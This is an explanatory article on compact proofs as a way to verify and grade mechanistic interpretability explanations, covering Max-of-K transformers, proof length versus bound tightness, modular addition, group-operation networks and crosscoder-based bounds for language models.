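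The low-rank versions save almost no computation at this size, and the one for the QK table takes slightly more. Adding up the 35 simple products one at a time takes about as many operations as the multiplication they replace, and the proof must also verify the singular value decompositions. The advantage is that the number of steps grows more slowly with model size. Bounding the QK remainder takes about vd² steps instead of v²d, and the direct path takes only about vd. For a vocabulary size v of 50,000 and a width d of 1,000, v²d is 2.5 trillion, vd² is 50 billion and vd is 50 million.

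### Errors that multiply

The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to shorten the QK part further. To reduce its computation from vd² to vd, the proof can't multiply any two of the four matrices' remainders together, so Gross and colleagues applied the max row-diff trick at every multiplication. In the seed 123 model, this raises the bound on the row difference from 5.67 to 97, although the true value is 1.85.

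The reason is that each step replaces numbers with their absolute values. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms all have size 1 and random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, in size. Their absolute values add up to 32. In the real model, applying the trick once makes the bound about four times too large. Multiplying the four matrices together takes three applications, which make the bound 52 times too large, a factor of about 3.7 per multiplication.

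An error of 97 can offset a 14-unit lead in token value. The maximum must therefore exceed the runner-up by 14 before the proof can guarantee it a higher attention score, and by about 17 before it gets enough attention to pass the check. Only 32% of lists have a gap of 17 or more. This is very close to the average bound of 0.316, but the match is partly luck because the estimate combines figures from one model with averages over all of them.

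This approach gives a bound of 0.316, which is weak but not vacuous, although Gross and colleagues call the result trivial in the main text of their paper. "Trivial" better describes the result with Frobenius norms. There the error is equivalent to 390 units, far more than the whole token range of 0 to 63, so the proof can certify only lists that repeat a single value.

The remainders appear to have no structure that a proof could use. Their entries look as if they came from a normal distribution. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random numbers of the same kind, the largest row difference of the product was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders aren't pure noise. The errors are larger where both the query token and the attended token are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that training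 leaves these larger errors in place because a large maximum is usually further from the runner-up. But this pattern makes the true error larger than it would be by chance, and it doesn't provide a way to prove with little computation that the error is small.

They also speculate that many networks may have no short, understandable reason why small errors don't accumulate. Each error would have its own sign, and the only way to find out that the errors cancel would be to add them.

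Gross told Filan that noise of this kind was the biggest obstacle to proofs about neural networks, and described two possible remedies. If the noise does nothing useful, further training might suppress it until the worst case is harmless. Projects he was advising in early 2025 were trying this. But what looks like noise in one part of a network may be important in another, and then training can't simply remove it. For that case, he suggested replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. Random high-dimensional vectors, for example, are nearly always almost perpendicular, but checking this for a particular set means computing the dot product of every pair. If the vectors were chosen by a rule, the rule could limit how much they overlap. Both remedies change the network, so the proof would be about the modified model.

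### Why the OV circuit stayed at full length

All the proofs in the table still multiply out EVOU. The low-rank method works for the QK table because one component contains nearly everything that matters. One component can't be enough for copying, because every row of a rank-one table is a multiple of the same vector. The largest entry in a row is then always in one of two columns, depending on the sign of the multiple, so the table could copy at most two different tokens. The head has to copy nearly all 64, and it is unknown how many components it needs to do this with a safe margin.

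The max row-diff trick doesn't help by itself either, because it gives only an upper limit on the differences within a row. An upper limit can show that a remainder or the direct path is too weak to matter, but for EVOU the proof needs a lower limit on how far the diagonal entry exceeds the largest other entry in its row. For example, knowing that no two entries in the row for 42 differ by more than 60 would not show that the entry for 42 is the largest. Gross and colleagues were still analysing the convex-hull check that they thought a proof requiring less computation would need.

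Because of the work this one table requires, the total still grows with v²d as the vocabulary grows, however little work the proof does on the QK table and the direct path. One of the three large matrix multiplications remains, so even for a very large vocabulary the low-rank versions can remove only about two thirds of that work.

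## Judging an explanation by the proof it yields

Every sub-cubic proof multiplies out the EVOU table, which is also the part of the model that Gross and colleagues understand least. They see a general connection between understanding and proof. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove a good accuracy bound for it with little computation, so a proof can be used to grade an explanation. The proof's length measures how much work the explanation saves compared with running the model on every list, and the bound measures how well the explanation fits the model.

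It is easy to raise the bound by making the proof longer, or to shorten the proof by accepting a lower bound, as the brute-force proof and the null proof show. One explanation is better than another if it gives a higher bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. Gross went further in his conversation with Filan, saying that finding a reasonably short proof requires understanding the network.

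### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

Testing this connection requires a measure of understanding other than the proof's length and bound. Gross and colleagues use unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the model has the structure the proof relies on. To compute it, they divide the model into parts whose structure the proof uses and black boxes whose values the proof must go through one by one. A black box that returns m numbers for each of n inputs counts as n × m dimensions, and the unexplained dimensionality is the sum over all black boxes.

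For brute force, the whole model is one black box that returns 64 logits for each list:

$$64^4 \times 64 = 2^{24} \times 2^{6} = 2^{30}$$

The cubic proof uses the division into paths, so it needs only the entries of the five tables:

$$3 \times (64 \times 64) + 2 \times (64 \times 4) = 12{,}800 \approx 2^{14}$$

Both results match the published values, which Gross and colleagues round to the nearest power of two. The sub-cubic proofs replace parts of the tables with summaries, such as an average row or a rank-one matrix, and have between 2¹² and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions.

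The count depends on which parts of the model one treats as black boxes. Someone who knew only the architecture could choose the seven weight matrices and count 8,320 dimensions, or about 2¹³. Most of the sub-cubic proofs have the same rounded value, yet this count requires no interpretation of the weights. The measure therefore makes sense only if the black boxes are what the proof enumerates. According to the paper's list of contributions, Lawrence Chan developed the measure to clarify the paper's takeaway, so the team probably did not fix it in advance.

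### Do shorter proofs leave less unexplained?

Gross and colleagues plotted length against unexplained dimensionality for their 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call the correlation suggestive. The main types of proof show where it comes from:

| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
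| Sub-cubic, all tables multiplied out | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank QK table | 2¹² | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank QK table and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |

The pattern is clear across brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group, but it disappears within the sub-cubic group. The version with the fewest unexplained dimensions here is slightly longer than the others, though rounding to powers of two can make a small difference look like a factor of two. So the correlation is based on about three separate points, although 100 of the 102 strategies are sub-cubic. The 151 models don't add more points, because both quantities depend only on the shapes of the matrices, not on the weights.

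The two measures are also related by construction. Every entry that a proof has to look up takes at least one operation, so a proof with many unexplained dimensions can't be very short. A long proof need not have many unexplained dimensions, though, since it could do a lot of computation on a few parameters. The result is still useful, but it's weaker evidence than a correlation between independently measured quantities would be.

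### At a fixed length, better explanations give better bounds

The comparison between models is more informative. Several sub-cubic proofs replace EQKE with a rank-one matrix, which is closer to the truth for some models than for others. As a measure of the fit, Gross and colleagues divide the first singular value of EQKE by the second. The ratio is about 620 on average, with a standard deviation of 130. They compare it with the accuracy bound divided by the true accuracy, and for the strategy that uses the plain singular-value bound on the remainder, the best-fitting line is

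$$\frac{b}{\bar s} = 0.00020\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} + 0.44, \qquad R^2 = 0.41$$

The proof has the same length for every model, so length can't explain the trend. The line accounts for 41% of the variation in the bounds (R² = 0.41, a correlation of about 0.64). The effect is modest, with a model one standard deviation above the average ratio having a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. This strategy has the clearest trend of those plotted. In the four other settings, with lists of 5 to 20 values, R² is between 0.22 and 0.42.

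Part of this trend follows arithmetically from the proof. After the rank-one part of EQKE is removed, the largest singular value of the remainder is roughly σ₂, and the proof allows for an error of √2·σ₂. For two models with σ₂ = 10.3 and 15.9, one standard deviation below and above the mean, the allowed errors differ by about 8, which is equivalent to 1.1 units of token value. Each extra unit of required gap lowers the bound by five or six percentage points, so the bounds should differ by about six points. The fitted line gives a difference of about five, so the trend is about as large as the proof's formula implies.

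A steeper score slope could also contribute, since it raises the first singular value and puts more attention on the maximum. But it can't be the main cause, because the first singular value varies by only about 5% between models, while the second varies by more than 20%. The remaining variation in the bounds presumably comes from the copying table and the direct path, which also differ between models.

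The bound falls when the explanation fits the model less well, as a useful grade should. But the evidence covers only one kind of misfit, in one matrix, and the proof takes the size of that misfit as an input.

### Simpson's paradox

Across all the strategies, the relation between understanding and tightness is reversed, with more understanding going with a looser bound. From brute force to the cubic proof to the sub-cubic ones, the number of unexplained dimensions falls, and so does the average bound on accuracy. In their talk slides, Gross and colleagues listed as a puzzle the fact that more structure doesn't always give a better bound.

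The paper identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Here the groups are proofs of similar length, and within each group a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. But the proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and short proofs have worse bounds.

They attribute this to compression. If a model's behaviour can't be compressed without loss, a shorter account leaves out more, however good it is. For example, the statement that attention scores rise equally for every query token is far shorter than the 4,096 entries of EQKE, but it leaves out the faint bands in the table. A proof has to allow for the worst effect the missing detail could have.

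A fair comparison therefore uses proofs of the same length. With the 2²¹ FLOPs of a sub-cubic proof, brute force can check about 31 lists and prove an accuracy of 0.0002%. With the 2²⁵ FLOPs of the cubic proof, it can check about 500 lists and prove 0.003%. The sub-cubic bound of 70.2% is about 380,000 times its brute-force baseline, and the cubic bound of 95.3% is about 32,000 times its own, although the cubic proof gains more in percentage points.

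Filan suggested reducing the comparison to a single number by plotting the bound against proof length and measuring how much of the area between the brute-force line and the true accuracy the better proofs capture. For Max-of-K, the result depends heavily on the scale of the length axis. On a linear scale, the proofs capture about 91% of the area, because the cubic proof reaches 95% of the true accuracy at 0.003% of the brute-force length. On a logarithmic scale, they capture only about 40%, because no proof much shorter than 2²¹ FLOPs gives a useful bound. Gross thought that much of the missing area might be impossible for any proof to capture, and that the right comparison is with the best possible proof of each length, though nobody knows how good that proof is.

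### A loose bound can have two causes

Gross and colleagues attribute loose bounds partly to compression, and they also argue that loose bounds point to gaps in understanding. Both can be true, but then a reader can't tell from a loose bound whether the explanation is missing something or is simply short.

The strength of the bound also depends on the proof technique. The explanation that the direct path is too weak to change the answer yields a vacuous bound with the plain singular-value method and a useful one with the max row-diff trick. Someone who saw only the first proof would conclude that the explanation was worthless.

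Gross and colleagues reply that difficulties of proof are difficulties of understanding. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked closer and found that he didn't understand what the network was doing there. This observation is useful to a researcher looking for gaps in an explanation. But it is hard to refute as a defence of the measure, because one can describe almost any missing inequality as missing understanding. The difficulty with the copying table could be described either way, because Gross and colleagues lack both an account of how it copies and an algorithm for checking it with little computation.

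Filan, who had managed the research on a follow-up project, remarked that much of the work on these proofs seemed to be tedious bounding of error terms. Gross replied that a proof has to explain both how a network could compute the answer at all and why these particular weights come close enough to that method. The tedious work belongs to the second part, and he compared it to the statistical tests at the end of an experiment, which are much the same whatever the hypothesis. On this view, "attend to the largest token and copy it" can fully explain how a network could find the maximum, even if the proof for these weights gives an accuracy bound of only 0.28.

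### Facts that make no difference to the grade

Most of the reduction in proof length comes from knowing that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. According to Gross, this very coarse insight is all that is needed to stop the proof length from growing exponentially with list length. It shortens the proof from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁵ FLOPs. All the further detail about scores, ranks and averages shortens it by at most another factor of 16.

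A proof tests only the parts of an explanation that are needed for its bound, so a person may understand more about the model than the proof covers. For example, none of the proofs uses the near-linear rise of the attention scores, although it lets a reader predict which lists are hard. Gross and colleagues point this out and add that an automated search for short proofs couldn't be expected to discover this pattern.

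The authors also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model. But they describe how one could compare many proof strategies on one model and infer its structure from the one that works best. For instance, if subtracting an average improves the bound on the direct path, the token embeddings share a component that the unembedding doesn't filter out well. Such findings are informative, but mostly about the sizes of errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations that other methods have produced. Proofs can do this without producing new insights, so the lack of them counts more against using proofs to learn about a model than against using them to evaluate explanations.

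### Ablation and causal scrubbing

The Max-of-K explanation would score nearly perfectly on ordinary ablation tests. Setting the position corrections to zero left accuracy unchanged, and Gross recalled in the interview that replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one part seems even to improve accuracy. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, is a more systematic test. It applies resample ablation to all the activity that is irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the behaviour persists.

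| Test | Replacement for the unexplained parts | Result for the explanation "every part matters" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | Zero or an average | Perfect score, because nothing is replaced |
| Causal scrubbing | Values from other inputs | Perfect score, for the same reason |
| Proof | The worst possible values | Perfect bound, but at the length of brute force |

The last column contains Gross's main argument for proofs. He told Filan that he wanted a measure that people couldn't satisfy with an empty explanation. Proof length meets this requirement because a proof has to connect the description of the model to its weights, and the computation for that counts towards the length. Counting the parts that an explanation names doesn't work, because someone can name a single part that runs the whole network. Description length fails too, because if the model were perfect, "it returns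 the maximum" would be a short and exact description that doesn't explain how the weights do this.

The drawback of judging explanations by proof is that the standard is severe. Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows while also showing that nothing in the body acts like a poison. Most interpretability research studies the structure that is present and spends little time ruling out structure that could cause other behaviour. Gross said that current work on language models looks horrible by the standard of proofs, although he thinks it is going decently if the aim is to discover meaningful structure.

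Severity also makes the measure less useful for comparing explanations. If two explanations of a large model both give vacuous bounds, the bounds can't rank them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, still takes proof length as a measure of understanding, but its bounds for a full language model are vacuous, so it uses individual error terms inside the proof instead. Causal scrubbing can still produce a usable score when the bounds are vacuous. Filan said in its favour that it had shown some published explanations to be worse than researchers had believed. Gross agreed that it is a good method, and expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look much like it, but to also account for the amount of computation required.

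### Other assessments and a rival measure

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising because they address accuracy and simplicity together. They also rate compact proofs well on being "hard to vary", meaning that small changes to an explanation make it worse. Their assessment is not independent, because Jaburi contributed the text of one proof to the Max-of-K paper and worked with Gross on a later one.

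Even so, they regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. One can count the entities in an explanation, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Another option is proof length, which reflects how much work it takes to check the explanation. Some explanations, such as "the small errors cancel", are short to write but take a lot of work to check.

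*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses description length instead. It attributes the difficulty of evaluating explanations automatically to the lack of a universal metric, and proposes "compositional description length", which adds the cost of the explanation's structure to the cost of aligning it with the model. The paper acknowledges that the alignment cost is subjective. Proof length avoids that problem, but it depends on how clever the person writing the proof is.

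Judging explanations by their proofs is most useful when a reader might find two competing explanations equally convincing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that two teams studying networks trained on group multiplication, an algebraic task, proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. Wilson Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross later used proofs to compare explanations on this task, and a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

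### A checklist for reading such a proof

1. Write down the theorem: which weights, which distribution of inputs, and what counts as a right answer. A bound of 70% on all lists says little about lists with close values.
2. Compare the bound with the true accuracy, or with an estimate from a random sample, and with what brute force could prove for the same number of FLOPs.
3. Find out what the length includes. For the sub-cubic proof, for example, it leaves out the search for the gaps.
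4. Run the bounding program on untrained and deliberately damaged models that are small enough to test in full. If it ever returns a bound above the exact accuracy, the proof is wrong.
5. For each claim in the explanation, look for the step that uses it. If the proof still works without the claim, as with the linear scores, the bound is no evidence for it.
6. Build a model by hand that follows the explanation exactly, and run the proof on that. A loose bound there points to the technique. If it is tight there and loose on the trained model, the trained model departs from the explanation in a way that the proof can't control.
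7. Recount the unexplained dimensions from the entries that the program reads, and check whether a different choice of black boxes would change the comparison.
8. Ask for the groups of inputs that the proof fails to certify, and test the model on them directly. The model may well get most of them right, in which case the proof is what needs improving.

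## Applying the method to longer lists and other networks

Running the model on every list is barely practical at K = 4, so longer lists require a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, 151 in each of four larger settings, and reused the same proof strategies on them.

| K | Number of values | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic bound | Cubic FLOPs | Sub-cubic FLOPs |
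|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 2²⁵ | 2²¹ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 2²⁶ | 2²² |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 2²⁸ | 2²³ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 2²⁹ | 2²⁴ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 2³¹ | 2²⁴ |

The accuracy at K = 4 is exact, and the others are estimates from importance sampling. At K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs by the published estimate, while the cubic proof ran in under two minutes.

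The cubic proof stays short because an extra position in the list adds few new cases. Each case is a maximum, a query token, a third token and the number of copies of the third token, and only that last number can grow with K. The total is

$$64 + 2{,}016\,K + 85{,}344\,(K-2)$$

At K = 20 this gives about 1.6 million cases, which cover all 64²⁰ lists (about 10³⁶). Doubling the vocabulary lengthens the proof more. At K = 10, it makes the cubic proof eight times longer, but brute force about a thousand times longer.

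### Why the bounds fall, and what they imply about the slope

The cubic bound falls by seven percentage points between K = 4 and K = 20, while the estimated accuracy falls by less than half a point. A longer list makes the proof's worst case harsher. For example, a list of 20 values might contain one 42, one 41 and 18 small values, one of which is the query token. The proof certifies this list only if the model also gets the right answer on the pure sequence made up of the 42, the query token and 18 copies of 41.

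If the score slope were 1.236, the average for the K = 4 models, the 42 would get 16% of the attention in that pure sequence. A maximum two above the runner-up would get 40% of the attention. Lists with a single maximum that leads by one or two make up 40% of all lists at K = 20, so if the head copied all values equally well, the bound could hardly exceed 60%. The actual bound is 88.4%, which suggests that the models trained on longer lists learned a steeper slope.

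The bound also gives a rough estimate of the slope. For the maximum to outweigh 18 copies of a runner-up one below it, the slope must exceed ln(18), about 2.9. Lists with a single maximum that leads by exactly one make up 23% of the total, but the average proof leaves only 11.6% of lists uncertified, so many of these lists must pass. The slope is therefore probably close to 2.9. This estimate is inferred from the bounds, and reading the slope from the weights would settle it.

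The sub-cubic bound falls faster because it gives up on lists with close runner-ups, which become common as lists grow. The share of lists with a gap of at least g is almost exactly

$$\left(\frac{65-g}{64}\right)^{K}$$

For g = 3 this is 88% at K = 4 and 53% at K = 20. The small slip in the printed counting step also matters more here. With a gap of 2 everywhere, the proof would certify 73% of lists at K = 20, but the printed formula would give only about 54%. If the code has the same slip, the published 0.561 could be well below what the proof establishes.

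The mean+diff trick raises the sub-cubic bound by 35 percentage points at K = 4 but by only 7.5 at K = 20. The trick doesn't address close runner-ups, so this also suggests that they cause most of the loss in long lists.

Close runner-ups can't explain the result for 128 values. They are rarer with twice as many values, yet both bounds are lower than for 64 values at the same K. If the width of the residual stream stayed at 32, it had to represent twice as many tokens, which may have made the copying less even and so lowered the bounds.

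### Numbers written as several digits

Using one token per value is impractical for large numbers, so Thaker also trained models on pairs of five-digit numbers with one token per digit. He padded each number with leading zeros and placed a marker token before each number and before the answer. The model had to produce the larger number digit by digit.

Accuracy stopped rising at about 60%. For 80828 and 31326 the model answered 81826, and for 72335 and 26144 it answered 72144. Each digit of these answers matches the digit in the same position in one of the two numbers, but the model switches between the numbers. Accuracy rose to almost 100% after Thaker gave the model two layers and two heads. He changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the second layer contributed. Bau Lab's two-digit model also has two layers.

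There is a simple argument that one layer with one head and no MLP can't be enough. Consider four inputs:

| Input | Correct units digit |
|---|---|
| 47, 12 | 7 |
| 12, 47 | 7 |
| 42, 17 | 2 |
| 17, 42 | 2 |

Suppose the model reads the units digit of the answer from the same query token and position each time. Let sᵢ be the attention score of the digit at position i, vᵢ the amount by which that digit raises the logit of 7 above the logit of 2, and c the constant contribution of the direct path. The lead of 7 over 2 is then

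$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} + c = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + c)}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign of the lead depends on the numerator. The numerator is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends only on the token's digit and position. Taken together, the first two inputs contain the same digits at the same positions as the last two, so the numerators of each pair add up to the same total. Correct answers would require a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, so at least one of the four answers is wrong, whatever the weights are.

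The argument is that with a single attention layer, the score of a units digit can't depend on the tens digit beside it. It doesn't cover models with several heads or an MLP. With two layers, the first can copy the tens digit to the position of the units digit, so that the second can compare whole numbers.

A proof for such a model would need several new parts. It would have to show that the first layer attends to the right neighbour, so the position terms, which are negligible in the one-layer model, would become essential. The vector the first layer writes would vary somewhat with the rest of the list, so every entry in the second layer's attention table would become a range. The worst order of the tokens would have to keep each number's digits together, and the proof would have to certify every digit of the answer.

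The number of cases would also grow quickly with the number of digits. Going through all triples of two-digit numbers means about a million cases, which is manageable, but five-digit numbers would give 10¹⁵. For two five-digit numbers, one could instead group the inputs by the first place where they differ and the two digits there, which gives only 5 × 90 = 450 groups plus the pairs of equal numbers. This grouping would work only if the model compares numbers place by place.

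### Modular addition: a proof for an MLP

Max-of-K models have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead studies a transformer that has an MLP and whose attention weights are fixed at one half for each of the two inputs. Its task is to add two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The MLP has 512 neurons, each of which applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

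Earlier studies had worked out most of the algorithm. The model represents each number as an angle on a few circles, one for each frequency k (a multiple of 2π/59). Averaging the two inputs a and b gives

$$\frac{\cos ka + \cos kb}{2} = \cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2}$$

and the same with sines. The MLP then doubles the angle k(a + b)/2 to k(a + b), and the output matrix gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to

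$$\left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos k(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is largest when c is the correct sum. But researchers had confirmed the doubling step only by running the MLP on every input, which is a brute-force proof for that part of the network.

Yip and colleagues explained the doubling as numerical integration. They found that nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Within a frequency, each neuron has an input phase φ, which determines the angle it responds to most, and an output phase very close to 2φ. The input phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' outputs therefore approximates the integral

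$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos k(a+b-c)$$

in the way that one estimates the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its weights determine the width, and the curve at its phase determines the height.

One formula gives the integral's value for every input, so the proof only has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to describe exactly, and an absolute-value part. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the rectangle is wrong by at most 2x. Adding up these errors over all neurons, together with the error from output phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for all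 a, b and c. The calculation goes through the neurons once, so it takes time linear in their number.

For the main model, the errors relative to the average size of the integral are:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They are non-vacuous because an MLP that output zero would have a relative error of about 1. Proving an answer correct would also require showing that the error is smaller than the correct answer's lead over every other answer, so these are not accuracy bounds.

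Uneven spacing explains only part of the difference. For frequency 12, the phases are 0.054 apart on average, so there are about 116 neurons. Even if the phases were evenly spaced and the rectangles equally wide, the same method would give a bound of about 0.2, four times the actual error. The method assumes that all rectangles err in the same direction, but a rectangle that is too high on one side of its phase is often too low on the other. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that errors in neighbouring regions partly cancel, and that they don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently.

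Repeating the analysis on 151 models showed that in 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on the input and output sides (leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant). These 100 models have 358 combinations of model and frequency, and 82% of those had actual errors below 0.1, with a median bound of 0.40. The interpretation therefore fits most, but not all, of the trained models.

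It also leaves out part of the logits. The first factor in the logit formula is close to zero for some pairs a and b, so the model should do poorly on them at that frequency. But a formula without this factor fits the real logits better, with an R² of 0.98 instead of 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. This second frequency raises the correct answer's logit relative to the others for the pairs where the main frequency contributes little.

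### Group operations: comparing a model with an ideal version

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved accuracy bounds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each input is a pair of reorderings of five objects, and the correct output is the reordering produced by combining them. There are 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 input pairs.

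Their explanation starts from five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Every reordering x has a matrix ρ(x) that moves these points among themselves. For inputs x and y, the logit of a candidate answer z is approximately a sum of circuits of the form

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{T}\rho(x^{-1}z\,y^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{T}(b-b')\big]$$

where b and b′ run over the points and a is a fixed direction. (Some circuits use a different set of points.) For the correct answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and bᵀb′ is largest when b and b′ are the same point. Because of the minus sign, those terms would lower the correct answer's logit most, but the ReLU makes them zero.

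The formula depends on x, y and z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If an ideal network that follows the formula exactly gets one input pair right, it gets every pair right by the same margin, so running it on one pair is enough to check them all.

The proof first builds this ideal network from labels that describe each neuron's role. It computes the ideal network's margin, then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones on each input pair. The proof counts the real network as correct on a pair if the margin is larger than that bound. This single comparison covers the whole network, whereas the Max-of-K proofs bound the error of each table separately.

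Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks:

| Method | Average bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| New explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | |
| Older coset explanation | 0% | |

The average of 50.4% is misleading because most individual bounds are close to either 100% or 0%. The 55 networks that fit the explanation account for nearly all of this average, and 45 networks have a bound of at least 95%. The new proof saves a modest amount of time for a group of this size. In theory, the time brute force takes grows with the cube of the number of reorderings, while the time for the new proof grows with the square, so the saving should increase for larger groups.

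Wu and colleagues also examined the networks for which their proofs gave poor bounds, and found that many departed from the explanation. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. All the networks had the properties that the two older explanations describe, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed the departures. This is better evidence that researchers can learn from proofs than the Max-of-K work provides. The figure of 91.7% should be treated with some caution, because the researchers looked for departures after seeing which bounds were poor.

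The 0% bound for the coset explanation is weaker evidence. Cosets are the equal-sized groups of reorderings on which a neuron's input is nearly constant. The explanation correctly describes a property of the neurons but leaves many weights undetermined, so the proof has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues say some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. They regard a tight bound as strong support for an explanation, but a vacuous bound like this one as weak evidence against it.

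They found the opposite imbalance in tests that intervene on a network's activity. The tests that had been used to support the coset explanation gave results in the same direction when applied to a network for which that explanation could not be true. Failing such tests can count strongly against an explanation, but passing them proves less.

### Language models and the crosscoder recipe

In all these cases, people wrote the proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general procedure to replace this manual work. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that represents a model's activity at many layers with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The same active features have to reconstruct the activity at every layer, so they provide a simplified version of the whole computation.

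The proof bounds how far the real activity can be from this reconstruction. Let εₗ be the bound after layer l. Then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs and τₗ is the new error at that layer. The new error arises because passing the features through the layer doesn't give exactly the next layer's reconstruction.

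Part of τₗ is an interaction error, which arises because the recipe treats each feature as if it acted alone, although a neuron usually receives input from several at once. In an MLP layer, the proof keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the absolute contributions of the others as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounts for only 30% of the total on average, so the other 70% counts as error.

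A bound for one MLP layer can survive this, and the paper's single-layer bounds are not vacuous. Over many layers, each new error is multiplied by the K of every later layer. Suppose each K were 2 and each step added an error of 0.1. After eight steps, the bound would be

$$0.1 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 128) = 25.5$$

compared with 0.8 if the errors simply added up. These numbers are invented, but they show why small errors at each layer don't guarantee a useful bound for the whole model. This is the compounding of errors that weakened the shortest Max-of-K proofs, now over whole layers.

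The recipe is also incomplete. *Interactions between crosscoder features* analyses attention only partially and does not treat layer normalisation in detail, so there is no finished proof for a whole language model. The recipe is meant to reduce the work on each input, but every input in the dataset must still be processed, whereas the Max-of-K proofs save work by checking many lists at once.

One remedy is to penalize interactions when training the crosscoder. This raised the largest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. Penalizing interactions reduces one part of τₗ but does not remove the multiplication by K.

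### Estimates based on typical errors

Gross and colleagues suggest another option, which is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically behave. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. This approach treats quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise, then revises the estimate. Christiano advised the Max-of-K project, and the Alignment Research Center funded it.

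The QK table shows how much this could help. Random stand-ins for its remainder gave a largest row difference of about 1.31. This estimate is about 30% below the true value of 1.85, but far closer to it than the bound of 97 in the shortest proofs.

A similar calculation works for modular addition. If the errors of the 116 rectangles at frequency 12 had equal sizes and random signs, their sum would typically be about 11 (√116) times smaller than the worst case. That would reduce the bound of 0.70 to about 0.07, close to the actual error of 0.05.

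Neither number is a guarantee. The QK estimate is too low because it treats the errors there as unrelated, when they follow a pattern. If the errors in another network happened to align, such an estimate could be far too optimistic, and the calculation would not show it.

Random sampling already measures average accuracy well and with little work, so such estimates could be more useful for failures that are too rare to sample. At K = 20, only 1,260 of the 10³⁶ lists have one maximum and nineteen copies of the number just below it. No random sample of practical size would include one of these lists, but the score slope and the copying table are enough to estimate what the model does on them.
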